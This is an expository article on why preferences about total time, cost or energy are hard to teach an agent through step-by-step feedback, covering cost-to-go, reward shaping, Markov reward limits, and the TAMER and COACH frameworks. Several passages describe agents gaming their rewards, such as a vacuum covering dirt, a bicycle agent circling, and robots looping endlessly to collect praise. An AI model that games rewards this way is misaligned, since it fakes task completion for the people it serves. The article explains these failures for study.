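# Why preferences about overall speed or cost are hard to teach one step at a time

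## Teaching by single steps and judging by whole plans

Step-by-step instruction teaches a robot or software agent about one action in one situation at a time. While the agent works, the teacher tells it what to do next, approves or disapproves of what it has just done, or intervenes to correct a movement. But much of what teachers care about concerns the whole job, such as whether it takes less time, uses less fuel or costs less money. A standard that applies to a complete course of action is a whole-plan criterion. No single step shows whether the agent is meeting such a criterion, so a teacher who comments only on steps may fail to teach it or may teach something else.

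### Agents, plans and methods

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its situation (called the "state" in the technical literature) is what it faces at a given moment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as an example. The robot observes its situation through sensors and a camera, and its actions may be as small as turning one joint or as large as going somewhere and picking something up.

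An operator is an action of any size that the agent can choose. *Instructable Autonomous Agents* (Huffman, 1994), a doctoral thesis on agents that take instruction in ordinary language, treats an operator as something that turns one situation into another. Choosing an operator takes two kinds of knowledge. The agent uses proposals to identify operators that suit the situation, such as closing the hand when it is over a block that the robot should grasp. It then uses preferences to rank the proposed operators.

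A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an operator in each situation, including situations it may never meet. A plan is a single complete course of action from the starting situation to the goal. A trajectory is the record of situations and actions in one actual run. It can differ from the plan, as when a robot that planned to drive straight to the table has to go around a chair.

A method, such as a recipe, is a named way of doing a task that fixes its steps or subtasks. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, use baking to show when it makes sense to teach a method. Few people could work out how to make a four-layer key lime cake by searching through everything one can do in a kitchen, but most can follow the recipe. For puzzles and games, it makes more sense for the teacher to describe the goal and the legal moves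 and let the agent search for a plan.

Reward is a number that the agent receives for a step or a run and that training tries to increase. Writing down a good reward is hard. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone. The robot sees dirt only through its camera, so it may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. Metz and colleagues say that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself. This difficulty is a large part of the reason to have people teach the agent directly and let it estimate the reward from what they tell it.

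### Four ways to teach a step

The simplest form of instruction is a command. When an instructor ordered Huffman's robot to pick up a red block, the robot asked how, and the instructor answered with a series of smaller commands: go to the yellow table, get the arm above the block, move down, close the hand, move up. Huffman and Laird (1995) point out in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* that commands are especially common when people teach procedures. Most instructions also concern the current situation. In one record they cite, of a student learning to use a flight simulator, 119 of 508 instructions (23 percent) dealt with hypothetical situations, and the rest applied to the student's situation at the time.

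A teacher can also say which of two actions is better in a given situation. This is called an action preference, and it applies only to that situation. Researchers disagree about how hard these choices are to make. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that such comparisons may be easy to collect, since in a video game a person can look at one frame instead of a whole video. Wirth and colleagues call action preferences demanding because the teacher has to be familiar with the long-term outcome, and a later review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the same reason. The two views are compatible, because a single frame is often enough to tell which move looks better now, but the teacher must know how the rest of the run will go to tell which move leads to the better result.

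Giving approval or disapproval is easier than demonstrating the task. The teacher watches the agent and presses a button or says a word, which software converts into a number such as +2. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, favour this form because the teacher need not be able to do the task. To demonstrate a complete run, the teacher has to take the controls, which is impractical for some tasks. A robot may have more moving parts than a simple interface can handle, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert.

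Coding agents, which write and run software on request, can follow a stricter version, in which the agent waits for the user's permission before it acts. Many users tire of this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces an automated check that reviews actions in the user's place, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. This check still assesses individual actions, and it assesses their risk rather than whether the whole job is taking too long.

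The remaining form of feedback is correction. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a person can correct a robot implicitly, by pushing it into the right position, or explicitly, by naming a better action. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue that a correction should be read as a preference for the new motion over the one it replaced, starting from that point. The new motion may be only an acceptable recovery, not ideal behaviour. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, they found that when someone steps in is informative too. What happened before the intervention helped predict when people would correct the robot, while the correction itself was particularly useful for inferring what they were trying to achieve.

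Human corrections can fail to teach a robot how fast to move. In *PathTime-VLA*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a peg, open a microwave, and put a roll of tape in a drawer and close it. People demonstrated the tasks by remote control and took over where the arm was likely to fail. The paths they steered were good teaching material, but their timing was less reliable because it could also reflect network delay, the limits of the interface and the operator's habits. So the researchers separated the path from the pace, had the robot learn its pace from the outcomes of its own runs, and then used those runs to refine the paths.

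The finished system succeeded in 58 of 60 trials, compared with 57 for the version trained only on demonstrations and corrections, which ran at a fixed speed. The finished system's successful runs took about 39 to 52 percent less time on average. The difference of one success means little, but the time saving is large, and the human corrections had not produced it.

### Why teachers like single steps

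All four forms spare the teacher from writing a general procedure, which would have to state when each step applies and what to do about every contingency. Huffman explains that a teacher who works step by step need only suggest what to do in the current situation. The robot carries out the command at once, so the teacher sees the effect and doesn't have to predict what a long series of commands would do. The agent also asks for instruction when it is stuck, so the teacher gives it where it is useful.

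The teacher can also choose how to divide the task, giving ten small steps as ten commands or as two subtasks of five steps each. If the agent does not recognise a subtask, it asks how to do it. The number of possible instruction sequences grows quickly with the length of the task. Huffman and Laird report more than 100 for a procedure with six basic actions and more than 400 for one with seven.

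However, an agent that asks for help only when it is stuck will never ask about a method that works but is slow. Huffman and Laird acknowledge this limitation in their approach. Some other systems of the period had the teacher verify or alter every step. This solves the problem only if the teacher can recognise waste by looking at one step at a time, and the teacher has to check them all.

### Local rules and whole-plan criteria

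Huffman gives "Never touch a hot stove" as an example of general advice. It applies in every kitchen, every day, yet the agent can follow it by checking whether there is a stove, whether it is hot, and whether the operator being considered would touch it. One touch breaks the rule, whatever happens before or after. "Get it done sooner" is no broader, but the agent can't check it one step at a time, because a step that takes eight seconds could be part of the fastest plan or the slowest.

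Huffman distinguishes local control, where the agent decides using the information available at the moment, from global control, where it may need to gather information from several situations before deciding. A preference for faster or cheaper ways of reaching the goal falls under global control, because applying it means adding up the cost of the alternative paths. Huffman says a designer can build a global strategy out of local decisions, but warns that teaching one purely as a series of local decisions may be difficult. His thesis covers only tasks with local control.

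The scale of a person's feedback therefore matters. In Metz and colleagues' household example, the owner can mark single actions as correct in an app, praise how the robot folded one item, or say that today's folding went better overall than last week's. Comparing whole sessions is the natural way to give feedback about total time. The owner can also tell the robot never to fold shirts, since they go on hangers. That rule covers all of the robot's future behaviour, but it is still local because the robot can follow it one shirt at a time.

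Some waste is visible in a single step. If a robot moves too slowly on the way to the table and nothing else about the run changes, the run is longer by exactly the time lost, and an onlooker can object immediately. A step is harder to judge on its own when choosing it also determines which steps come after it.

### Two ways to fetch a block

Suppose a robot has to fetch a small metal block and can use either its hand or a magnet. This choice comes from Huffman's thesis, where it arose for his instructable robot, Instructo-Soar. The steps below are simplified, and all the numbers are invented.

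| Step | Hand method | Time | Energy | Magnet method | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to the table | 6 s | 2 units | Pick up the magnet | 3 s | 1 unit |
| 2 | Move the arm over the block | 3 s | 2 units | Carry the magnet to the block | 8 s | 1 unit |
| 3 | Lower the arm | 2 s | 2 units | Lower the magnet onto the block | 2 s | 1 unit |
| 4 | Close the hand | 1 s | 1 unit | Switch the magnet on and let it grip | 5 s | 1 unit |
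| Total | | 12 s | 7 units | | 18 s | 4 units |

The robot begins by asking the teacher which step to take first. A teacher in a hurry sees that picking up the magnet takes 3 seconds and the alternative takes 6, so they choose the magnet. That saves 3 seconds on the first step but commits the robot to a method that takes 18 seconds to get hold of the block, when using the hand would have taken 12. The teacher read both step times correctly but lacked the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from a given point to the goal. A teacher who also cared about energy would have needed weights for trading it against time.

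Researchers have tried three remedies. Designers can group steps into a hierarchy, so that the agent chooses between larger pieces of work instead of single movements. The agent can learn the preference about whole plans itself, for instance from people's judgements of complete runs, and work out which steps serve it. Or the teacher can give instructions for a complete method, such as telling the robot to fetch the block with its hand.

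## Why one step does not show total time or cost

The robot still has 15 seconds of work left after picking up the magnet, but only 6 after driving to the table. To judge the first step correctly, the teacher needs both figures, and can get them only by working out the rest of the job.

### Cost-to-go and the Bellman equation

Seconds, money and fuel add up, so the total for a plan is the sum over its steps. Write $s$ for the robot's situation, $a$ for an operator it can choose there, $c(s,a)$ for the cost of that step, and $s'$ for the situation the step leads to. The robot's cost-to-go from $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is $C^\pi(s)$, which is zero at the goal. The best cost-to-go, $C^*(s)$, is the lowest total that any policy can achieve from $s$, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

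$$C^*(s) = \min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + C^*(s') \,\right]$$

For each possible step $a$ from state $s$, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the cost of that step plus $C^*(s')$, the lowest total cost from the state $s'$ it leads to. The lowest total cost from $s$ is the smallest of these sums. If a step can lead to several states, $C^*(s')$ is replaced by its average over those states, weighted by their probabilities.

For the block, the calculation runs backwards from the goal.

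| Time still to pay | Hand method | Magnet method |
|---|---|---|
| After step 4 (block held) | 0 s | 0 s |
| After step 3 | 1 s | 5 s |
| After step 2 | 3 s | 7 s |
| After step 1 | 6 s | 15 s |
| At the start | 12 s | 18 s |

Now suppose the teacher says that operator $a$ is better than operator $b$ in situation $s$. Write $s'_a$ and $s'_b$ for the situations they lead to. The label is correct only if

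$$c(s,a) - c(s,b) < C^*(s'_b) - C^*(s'_a)$$

The left side is the extra 3 seconds that the hand method's first step takes, which the teacher can see. The right side is the 15 − 6 = 9 seconds that the hand method saves later. Each $C^*$ on the right is a minimum over every way of finishing the job, so a correct label on one step depends on the best total over everything that follows, even if the teacher never writes that total down.

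Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, uses the same equation with the signs reversed. The reward for a step is minus its cost, and the agent maximises the sum. Researchers usually also multiply the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Measuring total time requires $\gamma = 1$, so that a second at the end counts as much as a second at the start. For the sums to stay finite in that case, every policy must eventually reach an end state where rewards stop (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

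A myopic learner has a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$. For the block, the discounted cost of the hand method minus that of the magnet method is $3 - 5\gamma - 4\gamma^3$, which is zero at $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent with a discount factor below 0.5 uses the magnet and an agent above 0.5 uses the hand, although both use the same correct step times.

The advantage of an action is how much it saves compared with what the agent would otherwise do:

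$$A^\pi(s,a) = C^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the cost of doing $a$ now and following the agent's own policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the robot currently picks up the magnet, driving to the table has an advantage of 18 − 12 = 6 seconds. If it already uses the hand, driving to the table has an advantage of zero, and picking up the magnet has an advantage of −6 seconds.

Which step is better also depends on how the agent will act afterwards. If a clumsy robot needs 9 seconds to close its hand instead of 1, the hand method takes 20 seconds, and the magnet is the better choice until the robot learns to grip properly. A teacher has to decide whether to label the step for the robot as it is now or for one that grips properly.

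Step-by-step teaching can fail here in three ways. First, the teacher may be unable to work out the cost-to-go. Second, the teacher may get it right, but the agent may then use the label where the costs, or the trade-off between them, have changed. Third, for some preferences, no set of numbers assigned to single steps ranks the plans as the teacher does.

### When the teacher cannot work out the label

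With two options at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 possible plans. The Bellman equation reduces the work when many plans pass through the same situations, because the cost-to-go (the lowest cost of finishing from a situation) is calculated only once for each situation. But the calculation still requires the cost and result of every action in every situation, and someone watching a robot rarely has that information.

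Planning researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s. A person can usually measure how good a complete plan is, but Upal and Elio point out in *Learning to Improve Quality of the Plans Produced by Partial Order Planners* that this knowledge is of little use while the planner is still choosing steps. Their program, PIPP, takes a plan from a user and retraces it decision by decision. Wherever the user's choice differs from the program's default, PIPP completes the plan its own way and compares the two results. It can then store a rule for that decision. Applying the rule later takes little computation, but PIPP has to build a whole plan to learn it, and if the user's choice differs from the default at every decision, PIPP has to build a plan for each one.

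A teacher can also supply the cost-to-go directly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes an algorithm, AggreVaTe, that picks a random moment in a run, tries an action, and records the expert's cost to finish from there. The expert can either finish the task or estimate the cost. An agent that only copies the expert treats every departure as equally wrong, but an agent given the cost-to-go can tell a harmless departure from one that makes falling off a cliff inevitable.

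How far ahead the agent has to plan depends on how accurate the estimate of the cost-to-go is. Sun and Bagnell (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, show that with a perfect estimate the agent can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. With a poor estimate it has to look further.

### Rewarding signs of progress

A teacher who can't state the cost-to-go may reward signs of progress instead, and the agent may then learn to collect those rewards without reaching the goal. In a bicycle-riding experiment that Klassen recounts, the researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's miniature version, every step has a cost of 1, each step forward earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward followed by a step back earns a net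 1 (2 − 1), so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than one that finishes.

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, do this by giving every situation a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adding to each step the extra reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

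The potential can be any rough measure of how promising a situation is. Over a run of $T$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, this leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every plan from that start. The extra rewards therefore can't change which plan is best. They also don't change how the actions in any situation rank, because they shift the value of every action there by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$.

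This is potential-based shaping. The best policies with the extra rewards are exactly the best policies without them, whatever potential is used. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy look best.

On the block task, with $\gamma = 1$, the ideal potential is minus the best cost-to-go. Driving to the table then gives a shaped reward of −6 − 6 + 12 = 0, and picking up the magnet gives −3 − 15 + 12 = −6. These values are the two steps' advantages relative to the best policy, so even a myopic learner chooses correctly.

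If the teacher overrates holding a tool and gives that situation a potential of −2 instead of −15, picking up the magnet earns +7 and carrying it to the block earns −13. The magnet method still comes out 6 behind over the whole run. A learner that adds up the rewards over the whole run ends up using the hand, but a myopic learner takes the +7 and never counts the −13. The guarantee covers only the first learner. A person's approvals would have this form only if the person took back, when the agent left a situation, exactly what they gave when it arrived.

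The guarantee also doesn't cover how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful places. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with different estimates of $Q$, which may be better or worse.

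How a run ends also matters. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), runs stop after 324 steps whether or not the agent has finished, which leaves a remainder of $\gamma^{324}\Phi(s_T)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 4 percent of the final state's potential. Total time requires $\gamma = 1$, which leaves the full potential, so an agent could gain by being in a high-potential state when the run stops.

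The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical result assumes a fixed potential and that later work extended it to changing ones. A teacher can therefore start with a rough idea of progress and refine it.

### When the trade-off changes

So far the teacher has cared only about time. Suppose the criterion is time plus $w$ times energy, where $w$ is the number of seconds the teacher would give up to save one unit of energy. The hand method takes 12 seconds and 7 units of energy, so its total is $12 + 7w$. The magnet method takes 18 seconds and 4 units, so its total is $18 + 4w$. The totals are equal when $6 = 3w$, or $w = 2$.

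| Weight $w$ | Hand, $12 + 7w$ | Magnet, $18 + 4w$ | Right first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 | Drive to the table |
| 1 | 19 | 22 | Drive to the table |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | Either |
| 3 | 33 | 30 | Pick up the magnet |
| 5 | 47 | 38 | Pick up the magnet |

The first step alone does not show this. Driving to the table costs $6 + 2w$, and picking up the magnet costs $3 + w$, which is half as much at every weight. A teacher who looks only at the first step will therefore always choose the magnet, and when $w > 2$ that choice will be right only by luck.

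Even if a teacher does the whole calculation, their labels may be correct only for the value of $w$ they used. On a busy morning, with $w = 1$, they label driving to the table as the correct step. In the evening, with a low battery and $w = 5$, a robot that follows that label ends up with a total of 47 when 38 was possible. If the robot pools ten labels from the morning with ten from the evening, it gets contradictory answers for the same situation and may attribute the difference to careless teaching, although all 20 labels were correct when given.

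The label does not record the weight used to produce it. If the agent kept the two totals for each method, it could redo the comparison for any weight. It would then only need to learn the teacher's current weight, for instance by estimating it from their choices.

Costs can change as well as weights. Upal and Elio give the example of driving from X to Y, a single operator whose fuel use depends on the distance. So when PIPP learns that one decision is better than another, it also works out the starting conditions under which the better plan stays better, and stores them with the rule. For the block, such a rule would include both the advice to use the hand and the inequality $12 + 7w < 18 + 4w$, so it would remain correct if the battery or mood changed.

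### Parallel work, deadlines and budgets

Some totals aren't sums over steps. Suppose a kitchen robot bakes a cake layer for 10 minutes, makes icing for 6 minutes while the layer bakes, and then takes 2 minutes to put them together. The makespan, the time from start to finish, is the longer of the two parallel tasks plus the assembly time, or max(10, 6) + 2 = 12 minutes.

| Baking | Icing | Join | Makespan | Saved |
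|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 12 min | |
| 10 min | 2 min | 2 min | 12 min | 0 min |
| 4 min | 6 min | 2 min | 8 min | 4 min |
| 4 min | 2 min | 2 min | 6 min | 6 min |

Speeding up the icing by 4 minutes saves no time, because the robot still has to wait for the oven. Cutting the baking by 6 minutes saves only 4, because the icing then takes longer than the baking. Doing both saves 6 minutes, more than the two separate savings combined. No fixed credit for quicker icing can be right, since the same 4-minute speedup saves nothing with a slow oven and 2 minutes with a fast one. Upal and Elio describe the general pattern, in which a choice at one point may be preferable only if the planner also makes a particular choice at another.

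With a deadline, the right choice can also depend on how much time has already passed. Suppose the robot must be holding the block within 20 seconds and should otherwise use as little energy as possible. At the start, it should use the magnet, which takes 18 seconds and 4 units of energy. If someone first blocks its way for 5 seconds, the magnet would finish at 23 seconds, so the robot should use its hand and finish at 17. The robot's position, options and instructions are the same in both cases, but the correct label is different.

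The usual fix is to include more information in the situation. If the robot's situation includes the seconds already gone, the robot can use the magnet when no more than 2 seconds have passed and the hand when between 2 and 8 have passed. After that, neither method meets the deadline. In the kitchen, the situation has to include the minutes left on each branch. If they are $x$ and $y$, the cost-to-go is $\max(x,y) + 2$, each minute on the clock adds one minute to the total, and the Bellman equation holds again. For a spending limit, the situation has to include the money left.

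*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general version of this fix. Reward machines are small automata that record only the parts of the past that affect the reward, so the reward can be computed from the current situation and the machine's state. In the paper's mining example, a delivery earns 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the agent collected.

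Including clock and meter readings in the agent's situation greatly increases the number of situations. The fetching task has 7 before the goal, which are the start and three along each method. With a clock from 0 to 20 seconds there are 147, and with an energy meter from 0 to 10 units as well there are 1,617. Some are impossible to reach, but the agent has to learn what to do in the rest, and a label that once applied to a situation at any time now applies at only one clock reading. The agent also needs a clock it can read. In the worst case, the number of situations becomes infinite. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general procedure that merges two histories whenever they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. This procedure can produce an infinite set of situations even from a finite one.

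Some criteria need a different Bellman equation. Suppose the magnet always takes 18 seconds, while the hand takes 12 nine times out of ten and 40 when it fumbles. The hand is faster on average, at 14.8 seconds, but a teacher who cares about the slowest possible run should choose the magnet. The equation for that criterion uses the worst possible result of each step instead of the average. Other criteria, such as the longest single wait in a run, change how the steps of the run are combined. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) extends the Bellman equation to a broad class of these, provided the agent can update the criterion as it goes with a fixed amount of memory. This does not cover the median step time, because no fixed-size record of the past is enough to compute it exactly.

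### Preferences that no step reward can express

A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, is a step reward that depends only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such a reward can always convey what a person wants. It considers three forms the person's wishes might take: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each form, it proves that there are wishes that no Markov reward conveys.

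One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller case shows why a reward for each step can't express this kind of preference. Suppose the robot has to fetch one block from each of two rooms, using either its hand or a magnet, and the teacher accepts either method as long as the robot uses the same one in both rooms. For both acceptable policies to be best, the hand and the magnet must each be a best choice in each room. But under the Bellman equation, any combination of best choices is itself a best policy, so a reward that makes both acceptable policies best also makes it best to use the hand in one room and the magnet in the other. The problem goes away if the state includes the method used in the first room.

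Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when a person cares about several totals, such as time and cost, a single Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only if the criterion amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those totals. Time plus $w$ times energy meets this condition, so the only difficulty with it was that the weight might change. Maximising the lowest total does not meet it except in trivial cases, and neither does maximising one total while keeping another above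 a threshold.

The block shows how the threshold case fails. Suppose the robot may spend 5 units of energy per fetch on average and should be as fast as possible within that limit. Its best policy is to use the hand for a third of its fetches and the magnet for the rest, which averages exactly 5 units and 16 seconds. No weight on energy makes this mixture better than every other policy. Below $w = 2$, always using the hand is best, and above it, always using the magnet is best. At $w = 2$, every mixture has the same weighted total of 26, including the all-hand policy, which exceeds the energy limit.

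Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. An economist would model this with a curve on which each extra point adds less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't reproduce such a curve across all conceivable runs when the discount factor is at least one half. It can only multiply the total by a positive constant or add a constant to it. They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each situation has only one possible past and so already contains the history.

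How serious this limitation is depends on what counts as expressing a preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward is enough for any policy that picks one definite action in each situation. But the teacher then has to know the right policy in advance. Skalse and Abate also point out that agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

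Pitis shows how a fixed discount can spoil that ranking. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Pitis assigns a value to each path and to several routes that jump between them, and none of these values looks irrational. But with a discount of 0.9, the step rewards that fit the best choices reverse the order of two paths. The low path gets −30 instead of its assigned 100, and the middle path gets −20 instead of 0. No other fixed discount below 1 avoids the inconsistency, so Pitis proposes letting the discount vary with the situation and the action.

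*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Four of its five conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice. The fifth requires that putting the same first step before two plans only multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. A preference for less total time meets this condition with a factor of exactly 1. A preference for meeting the 20-second deadline does not, because adding a 5-second wait before both methods reverses the preference.

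Bowling and colleagues show that a preference that meets the four classical conditions but not the fifth still has a step reward, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is how much that step changes the value of the history so far. This is why a clock or a fuel gauge can make it possible to express a deadline or a hard limit on each run as a step reward. Neither can do this for a limit on the average over many runs, because such a limit can violate independence, the classical condition that a preference between two prospects must survive when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Whether the robot may use its hand on this run depends on how often it does so on other runs, and the history of the current run doesn't contain that information.

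Researchers have mostly responded by giving the agent more than a single reward per step. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of acceptable policies, apart from degenerate cases, as long as each policy is deterministic. Specialised algorithms also exist for thresholds and several kinds of risk, so an agent can still learn many of these tasks, though not from one number per step.

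*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a recent review, treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. On this view, it makes sense to compare notations by what they can express and how easy they are to learn from. Among newer approaches, the review mentions agents that keep a running total, called a stock, and can pursue goals such as keeping that total within a range. The robot with a clock is such an agent, and it still needs to learn a separate choice for each clock reading that matters.

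## What an agent learns when each step is approved or disapproved

A teacher who approves or disapproves of each step sends the robot a stream of numbers, and the robot's designer has to decide how the robot should use them. Depending on that decision, the robot can learn opposite behaviors from the same numbers. If the teacher reports how long each step took, a robot that adds up the times learns to fetch the block with its hand, while a robot that treats each time as a judgment of the action learns to use the magnet.

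### Verdicts, points and comments

TAMER, a learning framework from 2009, treats the teacher's signal as a verdict. It keeps an estimate, $\hat H(s,a)$, of the number the teacher would give for each action in each situation. In the simplest version, a signal $h$ moves the estimate part of the way towards $h$, and the robot picks the action with the highest estimate:

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat H(s,a)\,], \qquad \text{choose } \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

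Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each signal moves the estimate. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides each signal among the robot's most recent steps. The rule doesn't account for future signals, so a TAMER agent is myopic. It can still do a long job well if the teacher considers the later effects of each step when judging it.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a version that does its own looking ahead. VI-TAMER (the VI is for value iteration, a standard planning method) learns $\hat H$ in the same way but treats the estimates as points to collect over the rest of the job. It keeps updating a value for every situation,

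$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, \hat H(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

and picks the action with the largest sum in the brackets. This is the Bellman equation with the teacher's approval in place of minus the cost. With $\gamma = 0$, the robot behaves exactly like a TAMER agent.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) treat the signal as a comment on the robot's progress. On this reading it is an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the robot would otherwise do. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), stores no estimate of the signal and adjusts the policy directly. Write $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ for the probability that the robot chooses $a$ in situation $s$, and $\theta$ for the numbers that determine these probabilities. Each signal changes them by

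$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing the gradient by the action's probability corrects for the robot trying more probable actions more often. If the signals equal the advantages, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve.

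On this reading, the correct signal changes as the robot learns. The table shows the advantages, in seconds saved, for a robot that sometimes uses its hand (12 seconds) and otherwise uses the magnet (18 seconds). The last column adds hypothetical tongs, which take 15 seconds and which the robot hardly ever tries.

| Chance of using the hand | Average time | Hand | Magnet | Tongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
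| 10% | 17.4 s | +5.4 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| 50% | 15 s | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 90% | 12.6 s | +0.6 | −5.4 | −2.4 |

Praise for the hand fades as the robot adopts it, and the tongs earn praise at first and criticism later.

Whether a robot learns to prefer speed depends on how it interprets the teacher's feedback. A robot that adds up its points can find the fastest plan from step times alone, so the teacher doesn't have to look ahead. But the teacher has to send those times, and people who approve of a step usually send praise instead. If every sensible step earns +1, a seven-step plan earns 7 and a four-step plan earns 4, so the robot learns to take the longer one. A TAMER robot learns to be fast only if the teacher's feedback on each step already accounts for how long the rest of the task will take. COACH requires that too, and the teacher must also know how the robot currently behaves.

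### Positive circuits

Rewarding each step can also keep the robot from ever finishing the job. Suppose the robot is fetching the block by hand and the teacher gives +1 for each of the four steps. After lowering its arm, the robot raises it again. The teacher gives −0.5 for raising the arm and another +1 when it comes back down, so the robot gains 0.5 each time it repeats the two movements.

| Run | Signals | Total |
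|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| One detour | 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 | 4.5 |
| Ten detours | 4 + 10 × 0.5 | 9 |
| Endless detours | 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + … | no limit |

Each detour adds 0.5, so a robot that adds up its points with $\gamma = 1$ never closes its hand. Closing it would end the run and the praise, and no finite bonus for the last step can outweigh an unlimited total. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The agent in Klassen's miniature, which went back and forth to collect a bonus, was also in a positive circuit, but a designer had chosen its rewards, while the robot's come from a person giving ordinary praise.

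Discounting can stop the robot from looping. With its arm lowered, the robot can close its hand and earn 1, or keep raising and lowering the arm for a discounted total of $(\gamma - 0.5)/(1 - \gamma^2)$. Looping is worth about 0.4 at $\gamma = 0.7$ and 2.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the two options are equal at about $\gamma = 0.82$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot would finish only if the teacher gave more than 24.6 for closing the hand. The teacher could also remove the incentive to loop by taking the praise back whenever the robot retreats, as in potential-based shaping.

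### People training agents in real time

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), had evidence that ordinary teachers create positive circuits. In earlier training sessions with Tetris and a driving task, 45 of 46 people gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game praised more than they criticised.

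Their first experiment reused the signals of the 19 people who had trained agents on the mountain car task, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. For each person, the researchers fixed a model of that person's signals and had a new agent maximise the predicted signals at 15 different discount factors. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, in which the car had still not reached the top when the run was cut off after 400 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per run at $\gamma = 1$, where it failed the task, than at $\gamma = 0$. One weakness is that the 19 people had originally trained myopic agents and might have praised a far-sighted one differently.

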